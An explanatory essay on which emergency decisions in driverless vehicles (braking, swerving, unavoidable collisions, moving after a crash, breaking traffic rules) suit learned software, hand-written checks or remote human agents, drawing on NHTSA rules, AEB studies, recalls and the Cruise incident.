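In an emergency, an automated vehicle may have to decide whether to brake or swerve, what to hit if it cannot avoid a collision, and where to stop. It may also have to decide whether to break a traffic rule and when to move again. The vehicle has a few tenths of a second to make some of these decisions and several minutes to make others.

### Braking in the lane

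Many drivers have already delegated the decision to brake to automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems, which apply the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver fails to react. The last moment to brake comes 0.6 s before impact at 30 km/h and 2.1 s before impact at 108 km/h. No remote agent can respond that quickly, and a driver who needs an alert first will often brake too late.

The benefit of AEB is large, at least for collisions with a vehicle ahead. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) comes from PARTS, a voluntary data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 US states. Vehicles with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017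 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023. PARTS then studied crashes with injuries in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, reports up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Automatic braking may not account for the whole benefit, because every vehicle with AEB in the first study also had a forward collision warning, and some drivers may have braked because they heard the alarm. But the data showed only whether a vehicle left the factory with AEB. If some drivers had switched it off, the benefit of a working system is larger than 49 per cent.

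For pedestrians and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9 per cent. The study covers driver assistance in cars as old as model year 2015, so it is weak evidence about a robotaxi with more sensors. But it shows that automatic braking's good record behind other vehicles is no substitute for evidence about pedestrians.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the US rule, FMVSS No. 127, which is considerably stricter than the original version of UN Regulation No. 152 on AEB in cars and vans.

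| | FMVSS No. 127 | UN Regulation No. 152, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it must work for a vehicle ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Speeds at which it must work for a pedestrian | 10–73 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Result required on the test track | No contact, in tests at up to 100 km/h | No contact at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones |
| Failed test runs | None allowed | A small share allowed |
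| Switch to turn the system off | Not allowed if that is its only purpose | Allowed, but the system must come back on at the next start |

Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept a car that avoids the target in five runs out of seven. The agency refused, and probability supports its decision. A car that hits the target in three runs out of ten would pass that test about 65 per cent of the time, but it would avoid the target in all seven runs only 8 per cent of the time.

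Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to tolerate impacts at up to 10 km/h. The agency calculated that this would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. Even at 0–5 mph, it estimated a 75 per cent chance of minor injury to a pedestrian.

It is less clear when carmakers will have to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown, described how litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers uncertain. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land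 Line, quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group found it confounding that the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The objection has some force, though a robotaxi may have better sensors than an ordinary car. A developer cannot cite general market experience with AEB as proof that its own system brakes reliably at night.

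### The cost of unnecessary braking

A system that brakes for every possible danger will also brake for shadows. NHTSA (2026) investigated 695,000 Tesla cars for sudden slowing while adaptive cruise control or more advanced driver assistance was on. It treated this slowing as separate from AEB. Drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunny weather with shadows on the road. The agency found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026.

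Other cases did involve collisions. Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because software in the front camera could trigger the brakes without cause. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) lists 376 reports, including four in which another vehicle rear-ended the Hyundai. NHTSA is also investigating false braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017–2022, and one reported incident involved a death.

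| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars with driver assistance on | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyundai cars | 376 | 4 | 11 |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 69 |

People are more likely to report a crash than a brief jerk, so the last column probably overstates the danger of an average false alarm. The differences between vehicles are still plausible, because the Teslas slowed without stopping, while some of the Daimler trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

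These figures allow a rough comparison of harm and benefit. Suppose that a system prevents half of the collisions it is meant for, and that 1 per cent of its unnecessary interventions cause a collision of similar severity. The system would do as much harm as good if it braked unnecessarily about 50 times for every collision that would have happened without it. If 7 per cent cause a collision, the break-even number falls to about seven. A lorry therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a car. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, quoted by Land Line, says that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop differently from a trailer of paper towels.

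Components that aren't learned can also cause false alarms. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software failed to save its settings. The software reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left, so objects in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path. A hand-written checker with the same fault would command the wrong action every time.

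The dispute over FMVSS No. 127 is about whether a ban on contact will make false alarms more common. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation simulated a test with a partly hidden pedestrian and found that the car must respond within 0.35 s. It argues that the driver behind cannot react that fast and will hit the car. This argument is weak because the driver behind does not have to match the car's response time. With equal braking from 40 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond needs a gap of about 17 m, whether the car ahead took 0.35 s or 1 s to react to the pedestrian.

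Toyota argues more convincingly that at higher speeds the system must act earlier, when it is less clear what will happen. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² has to start 2.0 s before it would hit a stationary vehicle. If that vehicle is turning off the road, it may be gone before the car reaches it. Volkswagen makes a similar point about pedestrians who stop or step back. In 2024 NHTSA called these concerns largely speculative. It lacked the data to calculate a false-alarm rate, so its cost estimate assumed that false alarms would be as common as before. It also estimated benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, which leaves considerable room for error. In 2026 it asked for evidence on unnecessary braking, which is sensible before a stricter rule applies to millions of cars.

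FMVSS No. 127 includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, a temporary cover for unsafe sections of road. In the other, it passes between parked vehicles. NHTSA acknowledges that these tests are not comprehensive and relies on investigations and recalls to address false alarms they do not cover.

Tesla's drivers usually ended the slowing by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do that. Its software should therefore check for danger in every control cycle and release the brakes as soon as the evidence of danger disappears. A car at 108 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² for 0.3 s loses about 8 km/h, whereas a full stop takes 4.3 s and leaves it stationary in fast traffic. According to LandLine, Missy Cummings of George Mason University found that driverless cars brake abruptly for no reason. Jang saw no sign of this in crash records,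 but both findings can be true because most unnecessary stops do not end in a crash.

A developer can reasonably let a learned component command full braking without anyone's approval. The developer should pair it with a separate emergency brake, so that pedestrians the network misses still have some protection. The developer should also count needless stops as carefully as missed pedestrians.

### Steering within the lane and out of it

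At 108 km/h, a car can still steer around an obstacle for about 1.2 s after it is too late to avoid it by braking. Only onboard software or a driver already watching the road can react in that time.

A mistaken swerve is usually more dangerous than mistaken braking. A car that brakes for a shadow stays in its lane and loses speed, and the driver behind ought to have left a gap. If it swerves instead, it may hit a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle at almost its original speed.

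The manoeuvre also takes the car further sideways than it needs to go to clear the obstacle. A car that accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² moves 2 m in 0.9 s, but it is then still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s. Straightening out at the same rate takes another 0.9 s and another 2 m. The car ends up 4 m from its original line, which is more than the width of many lanes. It can counter-steer earlier, but then it needs more time to clear the obstacle. The system therefore has to confirm that the next lane will be clear for the whole manoeuvre.

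Steering within the lane is easier to justify. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. It can move that far and straighten out in 0.8 s, which may be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of its path. The checker only has to confirm where the lane edge is and that nobody, such as a cyclist, is alongside.

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, sets roughly this limit for driver assistance. It permits an "emergency steering function" that steers briefly after detecting a risk of collision. The function must monitor the surroundings and must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It may not cross lane markings except to bring a drifting car back, and it may move the car no more than 0.75 m towards an unmarked side. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also permits an evasive lane crossing under strict conditions. FMVSS No.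 127 requires only braking.

Some of the most impressive results for learned steering come from simulation. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that beat some of the world's best players of a realistic racing game. It had to control a car at the limit of tyre grip with opponents close by, which resembles an evasive manoeuvre. But the game supplied the exact positions of the track and the other cars, so the network never had to determine whether a dark shape was a person. The network could also crash during training without hurting anybody.

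Track tests offer more direct evidence, though for a narrower task. In *Neural network vehicle models for high-performance automated driving* (2019), Spielberg, Brown and colleagues used a neural network to predict how a real car would respond to steering. A conventional controller followed a path close to the limits of grip better with these predictions than with a simple physical model. After training on data from dry roads and snow, the network also adapted its predictions to the surface without a separate estimate of friction, which would be valuable in a swerve on a wet road. The experiment supports using a learned component to carry out a swerve, but it does not show that one can decide when to swerve, because the researchers had given the car its path.

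Hard braking should remain the default, and the car should swerve out of its lane only if a separate sensor and detector confirm the learned component's path. Some cars will then hit an obstacle that they could have steered around, but braking endangers fewer people who were not already at risk than an unconfirmed swerve would. Engineers can relax the restriction as evidence from track tests accumulates.

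### Choosing between unavoidable collisions

If neither braking nor steering can prevent an impact, the vehicle's path may still determine whom it hits. The vehicle has less than a second to choose a path and cannot consult a person. Philosophers and journalists have often discussed this problem, usually using the example of a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas from people around the world. Respondents tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. A year earlier, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving had issued twenty rules that forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, which rules out favouring the young. The rules place human life above animals and property.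 They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who take part in creating the risk may not sacrifice people who do not.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the core of this. The vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics. The law doesn't prescribe another way to choose, which fits the commission's view that nobody can program a response to a genuine dilemma that is beyond ethical question.

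A hand-written planner complies if its code contains no such weighting, which an inspector can check by reading the code. A learned planner could pick up such a weighting without anyone intending it. If human drivers leave more room for a child than for an old man, a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. Drivers may also steer to protect themselves even when this endangers others, and a network trained on recordings of their emergencies would learn that too.

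A difference in detection can have the same effect. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. A car with such a detector is more likely to hit a child than an adult, although no part of its software compares their value.

Age should stay in the data because a child may run into the road more suddenly than an adult, and the system needs to recognise a child to slow down early. But the developer has to distinguish using age to predict movement, which is legitimate, from using it to choose whom to hit. One way is to simulate the same unavoidable collision repeatedly and change only a pedestrian's appearance, keeping size, position and movement as similar as possible. If the car hit one figure in 10 per cent of runs and the other in 12 per cent, the developer would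 need about 3,900 runs with each figure for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A simulator can complete that many runs overnight, which would be impossible on a test track.

Many engineers think these dilemmas are too rare to guide design. De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020) argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that a car is unlikely to meet one, would struggle to recognise it, and would probably lack the control to act on a choice. A car with enough time to identify two groups of people and steer accurately between them would often have had time to brake. A special component for dilemmas could also malfunction in ordinary emergencies, which are far more common.

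The argument from rarity is less convincing for small risks. When a car passes between a cyclist on the right and a lorry on the left, every 10 cm it moves sideways shifts some risk from one to the other. A robotaxi makes this choice many times a day, and a learned planner may consistently favour its own passengers. Engineers can deal with this in advance by setting minimum distances to cyclists and pedestrians, and by making the car slow down when there is not enough room.

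In the rare dilemmas that remain, braking hard in the lane is again the better default. It will sometimes turn out worse than the ideal choice, but it doesn't require ranking people.

### Moving after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, in the next lane. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

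The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. It was designed to clear the road after some minor collisions, so it pulled the car over when the car should have stayed where it was. A side camera showed part of the woman's legs, but the software did not detect that she was trapped. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

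The Bolt made two decisions that evening, and only the first was urgent. When the woman landed in front of it, it had only a moment to react, which was too little time for a remote agent to help. Once it had stopped, nothing required it to move within seconds. Waiting several minutes on the city street would have delayed traffic, but other drivers could see the car and go around it. A remote agent could have looked through the cameras or called the emergency services. In Santa Monica two years later, Waymo's agent had time to do both before directing the car to the kerb.

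More driving would probably not have revealed the fault in time. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Showing a rate below one in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without such a crash, by the rule of three. A rule to stay stationary does not need that evidence, because it does not depend on classifying the impact correctly.

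Cruise's original design had a reasonable purpose, since a car that blocks a lane after a scraped bumper can delay an ambulance, and on a motorway the next lorry may hit it. The exception should therefore depend on the road and on whether a person might be involved. On a motorway with no sign of a pedestrian, the software can move the car to the shoulder if staying put is clearly more dangerous. In a street where people walk, it should assume that any unexplained contact may have been with a person. An agent should look at every camera view before authorising movement, and if the cameras cannot show the space under the car, somebody on the scene has to check.

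### Choosing where to stop

A stop after a fault allows more time than an evasive manoeuvre, but not always enough to ask a remote agent where to stop. In the earlier estimate, the agent took 7.8 s to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 108 m. Braking gently at 3 m/s² takes another 32 m. The agent can therefore help choose only among places that are at least 140 m ahead and that the car can still reach safely. If the steering is failing, onboard software has to choose the place alone.

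The software usually brings the car to its first stop, and a remote agent or a recovery crew deals with it afterwards. A learned component is well suited to comparing possible stopping places because it can consider shoulder width, approaching traffic and parked cars. It should exclude places that a map already marks as unacceptable, such as level crossings, tram tracks and fire station exits. If it finds nothing better, the car can still brake to a stop in its current lane.

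The vehicle should be able to move again after its first stop, because a stationary car can become an obstruction, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. It can ask an agent for a better place to stop, or move aside by itself if no answer comes in time and the way is clear. After a possible collision with a person, the stricter rule applies and the vehicle stays still.

### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid harm

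A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child. It has perhaps a second, and the decision to cross is part of the swerve. If it has to enter a junction on red to let an ambulance through, it may have five or ten seconds, which is still too short to rely on a remote agent. If a broken-down van blocks the lane, however, the car can wait, and German law requires it to propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor.

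Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest handling this kind of conflict with "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. The planner compares possible trajectories by how badly each violates the highest-ranking rules, and uses lower-ranking rules only to break ties. Suppose that avoiding harm to people ranks above keeping to the lane, and that keeping to the lane ranks above saving time. The car may then cross the line to avoid the child but not to overtake a slow van. People write the ranking, so an authority can examine it. A learned component can still propose the trajectories.

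Without such a ranking, a network that imitates people may copy their everyday violations, including speeding and rolling through stop signs. Exceptions that are programmed deliberately can also be mistakes. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph if no other road users appeared to be near. There was no emergency to justify this, and stop signs exist partly to protect people whom drivers fail to see.

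The exception should therefore require positive evidence of danger and end as soon as the danger does. The software should also record each violation and the alternative it avoided, so engineers and authorities can check whether the emergencies were real.

### Resuming after a stop

A vehicle has more time to decide when it is stationary than in any other emergency, but it may still move at the wrong moment. In Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, but a human agent's wrong answer allowed it to proceed, so human approval alone is not a sufficient check.

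NHTSA found that none of the AEB systems it tested worked below 5 km/h, and that some that performed well at high speed did not work below 10 km/h. A robotaxi may have other sensors for the area around it, but its developer should not assume that conventional AEB will prevent a collision if the car pulls away by mistake. A child in front of the bumper may be too close or too low for some sensors to detect.

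A learned component can recommend when to go, and in ordinary traffic it has to do so without approval, or the car would need an agent at every red light. After an emergency stop, it should recommend going only once the reason for the stop has disappeared and a separate sensor has confirmed that the space around the car is empty. If the software cannot interpret the scene, an agent can decide, with a second agent confirming any decision that would let the car move towards children or an injured person.

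### A proposed assignment

The table synthesizes the evidence above and does not reproduce a rule from any standard or regulation. The times are typical values, and the assignments assume a driverless vehicle within its operational design domain.

| Decision | Time available | Can a remote person help? | Assignment | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in the lane | Under 1 s in town, up to several seconds on a motorway | No | Learned component, without approval | Separate emergency brake; records of missed hazards and needless stops |
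| Steering within the lane | Under 1 s | No | Learned component, with a fixed limit on sideways movement | Lane edges; nobody alongside |
| Steering out of the lane | About 1–2 s | No | Learned component proposes; otherwise hard braking | Separate sensor and detector confirm the path for the whole manoeuvre |
| Unavoidable collision | Under 1 s | No | Hard braking in the lane, with no ranking of people | Simulations that change only a person's appearance |
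| Choosing where to stop | A few seconds to minutes | Sometimes | Learned component ranks places for the first stop; a person can improve on it | List of forbidden places; time limit for answers |
| Moving after a crash | Usually minutes | Yes | Stay stationary until a person approves; narrow exception for motorways | All camera views; somebody on the scene if a person may be under the car |
| Breaking a traffic rule while moving | About 1–10 s | Rarely | Hand-written ranking of rules; learned component proposes the path | Evidence of danger; record of each violation |
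| Breaking a traffic rule after stopping | Usually minutes | Yes | A person approves | Vehicle checks that the path is clear |
| Resuming after an emergency stop | Usually minutes, less if the vehicle blocks others | Yes | Learned component if the scene is clear; otherwise a person | Separate sensor; second agent where a wrong answer could injure somebody |
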